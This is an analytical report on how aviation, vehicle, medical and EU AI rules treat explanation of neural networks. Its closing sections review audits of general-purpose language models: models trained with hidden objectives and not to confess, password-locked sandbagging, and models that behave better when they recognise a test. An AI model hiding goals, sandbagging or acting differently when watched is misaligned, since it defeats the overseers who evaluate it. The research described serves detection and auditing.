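The newest explanation methods raise a further problem under EASA's approach, because the AI tools they use may need to be qualified too. Dreyer and colleagues, for example, use a second neural network to label neurons automatically. EASA's conference paper proposes that when an organisation relies on an AI tool's output for a safety-related activity without fully and independently verifying it, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The summary of NPA 2025-07 also lists AI verification tools without independent human checks among its exclusions.

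An applicant using automatic neuron labels as certification evidence might therefore have to qualify the labelling network too. Having people check every label could avoid this, but it would remove much of the advantage of automation. The applicant could still use labels from an unqualified network to think of new tests, because the certifier would rely on the test results. EASA's position on tools makes AI-generated explanations easier to use for debugging than for certification.

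### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA started later than EASA and took the opposite approach, working from individual applications towards general rules. It held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published its roadmap in 2024. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the roadmap's guiding principles include using existing certification methods wherever they work, starting with models that no longer learn, and introducing AI first where failures matter least. Experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights are suitable for gaining experience.

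Another principle is that AI should not be treated as a person, because its designers and developers remain accountable for it. Bezzecchi and colleagues infer that applicants will have to show that AI decisions are traceable to requirements and that people can understand or oversee them. Oversight alone would be enough for the second condition, and it could mean a pilot who rejects bad advice, so applicants would not necessarily have to explain the network's inner layers. The traceability requirement would be harder to meet if the FAA applied it to individual parameters.

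When a design doesn't fit the usual methods, the FAA and the applicant use an issue paper to record the problem and the agreed way of showing that the design complies with the rules. The FAA can then approve a method for one application without writing rules for all of them. Other applicants have less guidance as a result, and Bezzecchi and colleagues want authorities to publish more detailed issue papers for common uses of AI.

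In its meetings with industry, the FAA also described six characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements and support with evidence:

- **Precision:** how closely the model's outputs match the expected outputs in the data.
- **Behaviour:** what the model does inside and outside its operational design domain.
- **Expected error:** a statistical measure of the model's error when it makes predictions.
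- **Confidence:** a quantitative assessment of how good the calculated output is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when an input changes.
- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover all valid input values.

An applicant can measure these characteristics without knowing what any neuron represents. Sensitivity can vary between inputs, as it does in the toy network, so the applicant would need to measure it at many points to describe the network properly.

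The FAA and EASA also approach unintended behaviour differently. The FAA defines it as the model's output for inputs outside the operational design domain. Under that definition, engineers can deal with it by covering the domain with data and detecting inputs that fall outside it. EASA lists the absence of unintended behaviour as a goal of explanation, which implies that unwanted behaviour could remain in a model even after engineers have tested it throughout its domain.

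Suppose a runway detector relies on grass to recognise runways, and the applicant has listed weather, time of day and runway type as conditions but not ground cover. An approach over desert could meet every listed condition and so fall inside the domain, yet the data could look complete without including one. If the detector missed the runway on such an approach, that would be, under the FAA's definition, an error in intended behaviour that the tests did not sample.

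### The Collins cruise-level network

The clearest example of what the FAA has accepted is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to the pilot. Collins implemented it with a compact neural network instead of an algorithm that needs much more computing. The trial was deliberately low-risk, at assurance level D, because the pilot always decides whether to follow the suggestion.

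Collins began with a white paper for the FAA that contained three kinds of information:

1. The network's design and intended use, including its operational design domain.
2. The training data, how Collins had collected and prepared them, and the training procedure, with its tools and settings.
3. Test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and did what the advisory function was supposed to do.

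The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance with the airworthiness requirements, and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. It applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not relax its assurance requirements even though the network was only one component of a larger piece of software.

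Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no explanation of the network's inner layers in this evidence. Cofer, one of the paper's three authors, works for Collins, so the account comes partly from the applicant. The approval it describes covers a method for showing compliance, not the safety of every aircraft installation. Still, it shows that the FAA can accept a neural network based on its intended use, development records and test results.

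The Collins case supports Durand and colleagues only weakly, because level D requires so little. DO-178C does not require structural coverage at this level even for hand-written software. The case therefore can't show that the FAA would waive scrutiny of the inner workings at a level where it normally expects such scrutiny.

The task is also easier to test than runway detection. If the slower algorithm is reliable, Collins can use it to calculate the correct altitude for as many cases as it likes and compare the network's suggestions with the results, whereas nobody has an algorithm that gives the correct answer for every runway image. EASA calls a network that approximates a more complex calculation a surrogate model, and adds two objectives for such models. The applicant must establish how accurate the original calculation is, and must identify and reduce any extra uncertainty from replacing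 it.

### A joint standard that is still a draft

Manufacturers would prefer to satisfy both authorities with the same evidence. They can do this for ordinary software because both authorities accept DO-178C. In 2019, two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, formed a joint committee to write an equivalent standard for machine learning, called both ARP6983 and ED-324.

The committee's published statement of concerns lists explainability as a challenge because designers and users may find it hard to interpret or justify what a machine-learning system does. Bezzecchi and colleagues outline the process the committee has since drafted. Engineers define the requirements, manage the data, design and train the model, check that the requirements are right, and verify that the results meet them. They then confirm that the model still performs as well on the aircraft's hardware and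 software. Their outline includes no separate step for explaining the model.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting about the seventh draft, calls the approach performance-based "as safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is close to the view of Durand and colleagues. But the draft also contains many objectives for the development process. It excludes human factors, which a separate group is studying and where much of the work on operational explanations would belong.

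The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Applicants may not use it if the hazard analysis requires an assurance level above C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

EASA worries mainly that the draft standard will arrive too late to support EASA's rulemaking. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model rather than on how to evaluate the model they deploy. On this point the FAA is closer than EASA to judging the finished product, although the Collins evidence also included development records.

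The committee received about 1,800 comments in the first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, and aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. EUROCAE (2026) listed ED-324 as still under development in its annual report. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target date of 31 December 2026 for the draft. The group plans to publish supporting information and example uses by the end of June 2027. Applicants therefore have no finished joint standard on whether or how to explain a model.

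### What the limits on criticality mean

Bezzecchi and colleagues say EASA restricts machine learning to level C and below because operational experience with it is limited and accepted assurance techniques are lacking. The restriction also falls close to where black-box testing becomes impractical. The table applies the zero-failure rule to the FAA's limits, assuming a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

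| Assurance level | FAA limit per flight hour | Hours needed without a failure | Time for the fleet | Allowed under the ED-324 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year | Yes |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years | No |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years | No |

This partly favors Durand and colleagues, whose detector is at level C, where EASA and the draft standard both allow neural networks to be considered. But they present their argument as applying to certification in general, and no authority has accepted it for the levels at which tests can't establish the failure probability.

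EASA also limits how far applicants can rely on the components around the network. They cannot assign a network a lower assurance level merely because it is a small part of a larger system. If EASA decided that the runway detector could cause a wrong latitude despite the monitors, the detector might have to meet level B, and EASA would then not accept it.

The restriction doesn't support the advocates of explanation either. Their best statistical argument applies at levels A and B, where a developer can't replace an inspection with more test flights. EASA could make an exception for a level B network whose applicant explained its inner layers well, but it doesn't, which suggests it doesn't think current explanation methods can fill this gap. For now, EASA deals with the missing assurance by restricting what the network may do.

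The restriction applies whatever evidence an applicant has. If a small collision-avoidance network's failure would be hazardous, the ED-324 draft would exclude it even if it came with proofs of every property its engineers could write down, just as it would exclude a runway detector that nobody had analysed. This is crude, though understandable while authorities lack an accepted way to judge such proofs. It also means we can infer little from the absence of level B approvals about whether any particular type of evidence would be good enough.

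EASA is considering two changes that could gradually allow more critical uses. Under one, according to mefby's account of the proposed third issue, an applicant who shows that an AI system makes flying safer overall might have the required assurance level lowered by one. London's argument about medical AI has a similar basis. A special EASA board would decide on the reduction, which would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. The effect would depend on whether EASA applied its restriction before or after lowering the level.

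The second change would give applicants credit for experience from "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to gather data. That experience could be enough for a level C runway detector, but level B would require other evidence as well. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect EASA to revisit its restriction as assurance techniques improve, but they don't say that explanation, or any other particular technique, would persuade it.

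## Rules for cars, medical devices and high-risk AI in the European Union

EASA asks for development explainability by name. The rules for cars and medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act, also require explanations, but mostly of a safety argument, a product's limits or a particular output. One car standard comes closer to requiring an explanation of why a model works.

### Interpretability as a pass or fail test

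ISO 21448, an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken. For example, a camera system might mistake a person on a poster for a pedestrian and make the car brake hard in traffic. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to reduce the hazardous ones, both known and unknown.

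According to Fresz and colleagues, the standard recommends analysing the interpretability of machine-learning software to show that its decisions rest on relevant data and not on artefacts. Developers can make this analysis a pass/fail criterion when they validate the model. A model could then fail for relying on a shortcut even if it had passed its performance tests, which is close to what advocates of explanation want in aviation. But the standard only recommends this analysis, and a developer might try to satisfy it with heatmaps, without explaining any inner layers.

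A badly chosen criterion could do harm. When Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted tags in dog photographs, plain gradient heatmaps matched the tag with a score of 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the sound one. A rule that failed any network scoring above 0.75 would have rejected the sound network and passed the faulty one. It would be safer to alter the suspected artefact and limit how much the output may change, although that is a black-box test, which doesn't examine the network's inner layers.

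ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles more generally. BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* covers the safety-related properties of AI systems that can support a convincing safety claim. It applies to trained models inside the vehicle, but not to the development of AI outside it, such as in roadside equipment that detects objects. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, so a manufacturer's legal duties depend on the approval rules.

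### The United Nations driving rules

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that there are two versions. One binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and EU members, which recognise each other's approvals. The other is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can turn into national rules. The binding version is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

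A manufacturer must show that its driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does this with a safety case, which an authority or a designated assessor reviews, and a safety management system, which covers how the company controls risk. The evidence should include simulation, track tests and real driving. Regulators audit whether the manufacturer has considered all reasonably foreseeable conditions. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report serious events.

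The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The rules therefore require more than the statistical test that Durand and colleagues propose for aircraft, but the extra evidence does not have to concern the inner layers. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) on the draft from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lists six groups of provisions, none of which is about explaining the model.

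In May, the United Kingdom proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the level of a competent and careful driver, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). One company might compare its system with a model of a reference driver, while another might define how a careful driver behaves and check its system against that definition. An approval authority needs to know which method a company used, because the two could set different standards for the same junction.

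The rules do not prevent a manufacturer from including an explanation of a network's inner layers in its safety case. Siddartha Khastgir, a specialist in vehicle safety, calls them technology-neutral in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). Each authority therefore decides how much such an explanation is worth, and may be poorly prepared to do so. According to the proposal for a UN working group on AI, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, approval authorities and their technical services lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI.

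The working group has concentrated on development records. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* lists insufficient documentation and traceability among seven risks that span a system's life cycle. Another summary on GlobalAutoRegs states that these safety systems do not learn on the road, and that retraining creates a new version, which must be validated again. Durand and colleagues require a frozen model for the same reason.

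China has gone further with a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's delegate told the UN drafting body that the national rules were based on the global draft but added more detailed provisions.

### How driverless services got permission

Driverless taxis were carrying passengers in American cities long before the UN vote. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that the United States still had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems, so states have made many of the decisions. Under the California rules that applied to early services such as Cruise's and Waymo's, a company had to define its operational design domain and fit a recorder that kept at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision. It also had to certify that it had tested the vehicles and was satisfied that they were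 safe, but it did not have to show what its networks' inner layers computed.

Regulators could also withdraw permission because of how a car behaved on the road. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California regulators suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because they believed the company had misrepresented safety information. An engineering review commissioned by Cruise found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The reviewers could establish this from the system's records, without a general explanation of how its neural networks worked.

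Waymo kept operating. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for the company, reported about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than a human benchmark. This is good evidence about injuries but not about deaths, because at the average US death rate, human drivers would be expected to cause only about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles.

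The preamble to an EU regulation on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, states that these systems are so complex that manufacturers must supplement performance tests with documents showing that there is no unreasonable risk before a vehicle is approved. The UK has begun taking applications to run driverless taxis, buses and private-hire cars, according to Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI*. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 refers to the safety of careful and competent human drivers, much like the UN rules.

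### Calls for cars that explain their decisions

Many people want more than this, especially after a crash. Balcombe (2023) presented the "Molly problem" at a UN symposium on networked cars. In this scenario, a self-driving vehicle with nobody inside hits a girl called Molly as she crosses the road alone, with no witnesses. The problem is how the software can explain what happened.

The University of York argues for explainable cars by citing the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed in Arizona in 2018. But US investigators were able to establish that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

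The investigators learned this because the system had separate parts and recorded what passed between them. They could see that discarding her movements was dangerous without knowing why the network classified her as a vehicle. A single network that turned camera images directly into steering and braking would leave no such record, and examining its inner layers might be the only way to recover one. The case for explaining inner layers is therefore stronger for these "end-to-end" systems than for the Xwing detector, whose output goes to conventional software that engineers can inspect.

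Davies (2023), in *UK AI company launches self-drive tech that explains actions*, describes Lingo-1, a model from the British end-to-end driving company Wayve that answers questions about why the car took a particular action. When asked about hazards on a street in north London, Lingo-1 mentioned a row of parked cars. Wayve described Lingo-1 as a commentator that did not control the car, so this sensible answer does not show that the driving network took the parked cars into account.

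The technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of explanation for a system's decision. A rationale identifies causes that affected how the system made the decision. A justification only has to be sufficient for choosing that decision, whatever actually caused it. A fluent commentator might supply only a justification when an accident investigator needs a rationale.

*AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report by the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, recommends that vehicle AI explain how it reaches specific decisions from specific inputs. This would explain the system's outputs. The report also recommends that public authorities guarantee sufficient explainability. It says such a design ensures that identified risks do not return, but this is too strong, because only new tests can show that a repair has worked. The report also calls for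 constantly updated and randomised test scenarios, so that manufacturers can't design for a known test. These scenarios would do more to reveal failed repairs.

Some of the 2026 calls for explanations come from people with a commercial interest in them. *Self-driving cars aren't the challenge* (Horrocks, 2026) argues that the hard part is proving how the cars reach their decisions. Horrocks is an Oxford professor who co-founded Oxford Semantic Technologies, which Samsung owns. Computer Weekly reports that Oxford Semantic Technologies is working with a venture of the car supplier Forvia Hella on an "explainable" AI service to help prove that autonomous vehicles comply with road safety rules. Horrocks told IT Brief UK that the technology can trace decisions to the rules and logic that produced them.

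The commercial interest does not make the argument wrong, and a tool that checks each manoeuvre against the traffic rules could be very useful to a certifier. But if a neural network chose the manoeuvre, the check would not explain why. The tool could show that the car stopped at a red light without showing whether the network had responded to the light or to the car in front.

### What the US medical regulator asks for

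In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Explaining a recommendation can therefore help software avoid regulation as a medical device. The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images, such as a chest X-ray network.

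The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews neural networks in medical devices mainly on performance. In 2024 it published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* with the Canadian and British regulators. These guiding principles define transparency as clearly communicating appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available, logic". Logic here means how the device reached a result, and "when available" allows for devices whose makers can't explain this.

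The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that companies use their applications to describe the model and how they developed it, document their data, and report performance on independent test data, including results for relevant groups of patients. A description of the model's architecture shows how its layers are arranged, but not what they have learned to compute.

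Most AI devices reach the US market after the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A company can therefore use one opaque network as the comparison for the next. This is reasonable if the original evidence was good, but neither approval helps anyone understand how the networks work.

### Whether doctors need explanations

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam defend the emphasis on performance in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that current methods cannot reassure a doctor about an individual decision. Even the hottest part of an X-ray heatmap contains both useful and irrelevant information, and the map does not show which the network used. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume that the network used whatever the doctor would have looked for.

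They recommend thorough validation instead, both inside and outside the hospital where the model was developed. Like London, they point out that doctors already use drugs whose mechanisms are unclear. They still think explanation can help developers and auditors who look for patterns across many cases.

Julia Amann, Alessandro Blasimme and colleagues took the opposite view in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020), concluding that leaving explainability out of clinical decision support threatens core ethical values in medicine. One of their reasons was that when a doctor and a system disagree, an explanation could help settle which of them is wrong. They also argued that patients cannot take a full part in decisions about their care if nobody can tell them what a recommendation is based on.

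The disagreement is about both what doctors need and what current methods can provide. Amann and colleagues make a good case that doctors need explanations, but that doesn't show that a heatmap meets the need. In the British regulator's small pilot study, doctors who saw a wrong prediction with an explanation gave up a correct diagnosis. Ghassemi and colleagues have the better argument when it comes to approving a device that exists today.

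External validation, the remedy Ghassemi and colleagues propose, can miss a shortcut that also works at the outside hospital, as DeGrave and colleagues pointed out. Auditors could use explanations to think of further tests, a use Ghassemi and colleagues would accept. Neither side's argument requires an account of the inner layers. A doctor deciding whether to overrule a diagnosis needs information about the patient and would gain little from a list of the network's circuits.

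### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties on "providers", who develop high-risk AI systems, and "deployers", who use them. High-risk systems include some used in recruitment, education and migration, as well as AI in certain products, including many medical devices. The table summarises the provisions of the 2024 text that relate most closely to explanation.

| Provision | What the provider must supply | For whom | Does it need an inner-layer explanation? |
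|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Operation "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output, and instructions covering accuracy, limits and known risks | Deployers | No |
| Article 14 | Ways to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | People overseeing the system | No |
| Annex IV | The system's general logic, main design choices and assumptions, data and test reports | Authorities and assessment bodies | Probably not |
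| Annex VII | Access to the trained model and its relevant parameters, if other ways of checking have failed | Independent assessment bodies | No, only access |

Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A recruiter, for example, can do that without knowing what any neuron represents. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as an example of what overseers might take into account. It also mentions the risk that overseers will trust the system too much.

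Annex IV is harder to interpret. It requires providers to document what the system is designed to optimise for and "the relevance of the different parameters". "Parameters" more plausibly means input variables or design settings than every number in a trained network, because no provider could explain millions of numbers.

Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues concluded in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (2023) that the Act neither requires explainable-AI techniques nor bans black-box systems, and relies on documentation and human oversight instead. Some commentators had expected it to force companies to replace black boxes with transparent models. The paper analysed the draft, but its reading still looks right because the final Article 13 kept the phrase "sufficiently transparent" and the same purpose. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an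 explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but such an explanation does not show a certifier whether the system is safe.

Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems check their own compliance, so no authority or independent body certifies these systems beforehand. Independent assessors do check many medical devices. If they cannot verify compliance any other way, the Act lets them make a reasoned request for the trained model, including its inner layers. It does not require the provider to have understood those layers first.

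These duties do not apply directly to cars or aircraft, but the Act requires the European Commission to take them into account when it makes rules for those products. This is why EASA is drafting its own rules.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the general start date of 2 August. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. A frozen model sold before then could stay in use for years without meeting Article 13.

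The delay happened partly because the standards and guidelines were not ready, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The standards are meant to turn the legal requirements into working procedures. They could still make "sufficiently transparent" more demanding in practice, but requiring explanations of a network's inner layers would go well beyond the purpose stated in Article 13.

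### Evaluators and auditors in the ISO/IEC specification

ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in September 2025, offers methods that companies can use to meet such requirements. It treats evaluators and auditors as separate audiences from developers and users, and gives each its own clause. An explanation that suits one audience may be useless to another. According to ISO/IEC, explanations of a system's inner workings are more useful to developers, who can change the system, while explanations for end users may be less faithful to those workings so that they are easier to understand.

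An auditor who receives an explanation written for users could therefore be misled, even if the company acted in good faith. The specification also distinguishes evaluating the explanation tool from using explanations to evaluate the system. A certifier needs to evaluate the tool first and then the system, because a heatmap method that fails its tests cannot show that a network is sound.

ISO/IEC also distinguish two meanings of "black box". With a closed box, an outsider can obtain only the system's outputs. With an opaque box, people can't understand how the system makes decisions from its structure, which is usually the case when the structure has millions of parameters, according to the specification. Assessors who use the AI Act to obtain a trained model can examine its structure but may still be unable to understand how it makes decisions.

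The specification defines "behavioural accuracy" as how well the outcomes that follow from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. An auditor can measure this by running the system, but a high score doesn't show that the explanation is correct. If a runway detector relied on the grass beside runways, an explanation that said it used the tarmac's edges would still predict its decisions perfectly as long as every runway had grass beside it.

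## Evidence from audits of general-purpose AI models

Unlike a runway detector, which does one job, general-purpose AI models such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks as agents, using tools such as a web browser. No authority certifies these models the way the FAA certifies aircraft. The nearest equivalents are developers' risk reports, "system cards" that describe how a developer tested a model before release, and assessments by outside organisations. The developer still decides whether the results are good enough to release the model.

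### Tests that a model can recognise

Durand and colleagues' method starts from a complete operational design domain, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. Users can type anything, and an agent may have to use software written after the developer tested the agent. Tests drawn from recent conversations wouldn't cover the new uses people find as a model becomes more capable. Developers also can't count a single type of failure, because a wrong answer may be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in the next. Conventional software can check whether four corners form a plausible runway, but it can't check most open-ended answers.

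The zero-failure rule also assumes that a system fails as often in use as it does in tests. This does not hold if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model is always safe when it recognises a test and otherwise fails with probability p. If it recognises a quarter of 30,000 tests without a failure, only 22,500 count as evidence about p, and the upper limit on p rises from 10⁻⁴ to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. If it recognises 99% of them, only 300 count, and p could be as high as 1%. Recognition therefore weakens the evidence severely only when it is nearly perfect, and in that case more tests of the same kind barely help.

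A model can respond to being tested only if something in the input reveals the test. For single answers, testers can avoid this by replaying real requests. Agents are much harder to test this way because each action changes what the agent sees next, so testers have to simulate a whole company network or website convincingly. Testers with access to the model's inner layers can instead look for signs in its internal activity that it recognizes the test. Whether this works is partly an empirical question, which researchers have been studying through audits with planted faults.

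### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to exploit errors in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. They trained it on documents describing biases that reward models supposedly have, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model also exploited other biases described in the documents, which it had never been rewarded for exploiting. Its training had therefore produced a general tendency to do whatever the reward model would rate highly.

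Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had its parameters and training data, while the fourth could only chat with it. According to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues' *AuditBench* (2026), a later study in the same line of work, the first three teams found the objective and the fourth did not.

This result is limited evidence for the value of inner access, because only one team lacked it. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the chat-only team. The successful teams also had the training data, which included the documents about the biases, so the experiment can't show how they would have done with the parameters alone. Their methods included searching those data, provoking the model into odd behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into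 many recurring patterns that people can often name.

Durand and colleagues doubted that certifiers need to trace the training data, but in this case some of the best clues to the fault were in that data. This supports requiring the development records that EASA wants at least as much as it supports requiring explanations of the inner layers.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the audit thousands of times. They trained copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Some copies learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from 40,000 documents describing it. The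 researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two kinds of training data and the two methods gave 56 models.

The auditing agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in each set of runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

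| Tool, in addition to chat | Needs access to the inner layers? | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue raw text | No | 58.0% |
| Letting the model write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the model's answer | No | 51.6% |
| Altering inner activity to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The three successful black-box tools did better than chat alone only when another model wrote many varied prompts for them. They work because a model trained to hide something in its answers may reveal it elsewhere. For example, when the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers wrote the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the bias. None of the inner-layer tools helped the agent detect that behaviour.

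Access to inner layers helped with some models. Among those that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five inner-layer tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With chat alone, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs. With sparse autoencoders, it found the bias in eight runs, because they showed patterns related to AI governance that prompted it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with a tool that describes inner activity in words, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

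Among models trained more strongly against confessing, the inner-layer tools made the agent slightly worse on average, partly because they produced a lot of noise. The tool meant to make models more honest often made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. In other cases, the agent missed useful evidence. For a model that cheated on programming problems, the sparse autoencoder picked out patterns related to the format of competitive programming tasks, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable auditor might have made better use of the same clue, so the results partly reflect Haiku 4.5's ability as an auditor.

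For certification, the more serious gap is that all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark measures how often an audit finds a fault but not how often it raises a false alarm on a sound model. Suppose the false alarm rate were 5% and a certifier initially thought there was a 10% chance that a model had a hidden behaviour. A clean result from an audit that finds 58% of hidden behaviours would lower that chance to 4.7%. On the hardest group of models, where the tools averaged 22%, it would fall only to 8.4%. Both figures are far above the risks accepted in aviation, and this problem affects black-box tools as much as the others.

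Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that narrow extra training of this kind leaves traces that are unusually easy to read, so a fault that arose gradually in ordinary training might be harder to find than the ones they planted.

### Hidden abilities and hidden knowledge

Black-box tests are weakest when a model does badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer testing whether a model can help make a weapon wants to know the most it can do, and a model that underperforms looks safe. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one group prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Another group had to identify those models under a time limit. It classified one of the five correctly, and two after it was also allowed to train the models. Random guessing would get two or three right on average.

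The models that hid their abilities evaded the black-box tests by imitating weaker models. Probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a network's inner activity, looked more promising, but the auditors found them hard to interpret, calibrate and validate, and didn't trust the results. Harmless quirks planted as distractions also caused false alarms in several methods. Access to the models' inner activity did add information, but the auditors didn't know the probes' error rate, which a certifier would also need to know before relying on one.

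*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a much simpler experiment. Researchers trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then converted the activity in each inner layer into a prediction of the next word. When the secret word was "smile", its probability rose sharply around layers 30 to 37, although the word never appeared in the output. An auditor could identify the secret word from the inner layers without tricking the model into saying it.

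But tricking a model into revealing a secret is often easier than finding the secret in its inner layers. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) compared the two approaches on several kinds of secret. For most of them, the best technique was to force the model to begin its answer with chosen words. This is a black-box technique, so it doesn't require examining the inner layers, although ordinary chatbot users usually can't do it.

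More recent tools make better use of the inner layers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. They also tested methods of "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An ordinary exam would have shown only that the model no longer gave the right answers. When a developer claims in a safety case that a model no longer has some dangerous knowledge, the claim is about the model's internals, so it is natural to check it by examining them.

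### Checking for recognition from the inside

Anthropic used this kind of evidence to assess a commercial model in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An automated auditor had tested the model in many invented situations, and in about 13% of the transcripts the model said it might be in a test. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether its good behaviour depended on this suspicion, so they found patterns of inner activity that distinguished obviously artificial situations from realistic ones, suppressed those patterns, and reran the tests.

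The altered model misbehaved somewhat more often. Anthropic concluded that recognition explained part of the model's good scores but not all of them. As in the COVID-19 study's marker swap, the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect on behaviour. The experiment has a similar weakness, because suppressing inner activity can disrupt a model in other ways. The result therefore means little without a comparison in which researchers suppress unrelated patterns by the same amount.

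A black-box tester could have tried to get the same information by making the situations more realistic. That takes a lot of work for each test, and the tester can't be sure of having removed every sign that it is a test. Directly suppressing the model's recognition of tests avoids these problems if the researchers have found all of it. But the pattern they found might be only one of several by which the model distinguishes tests from real use.

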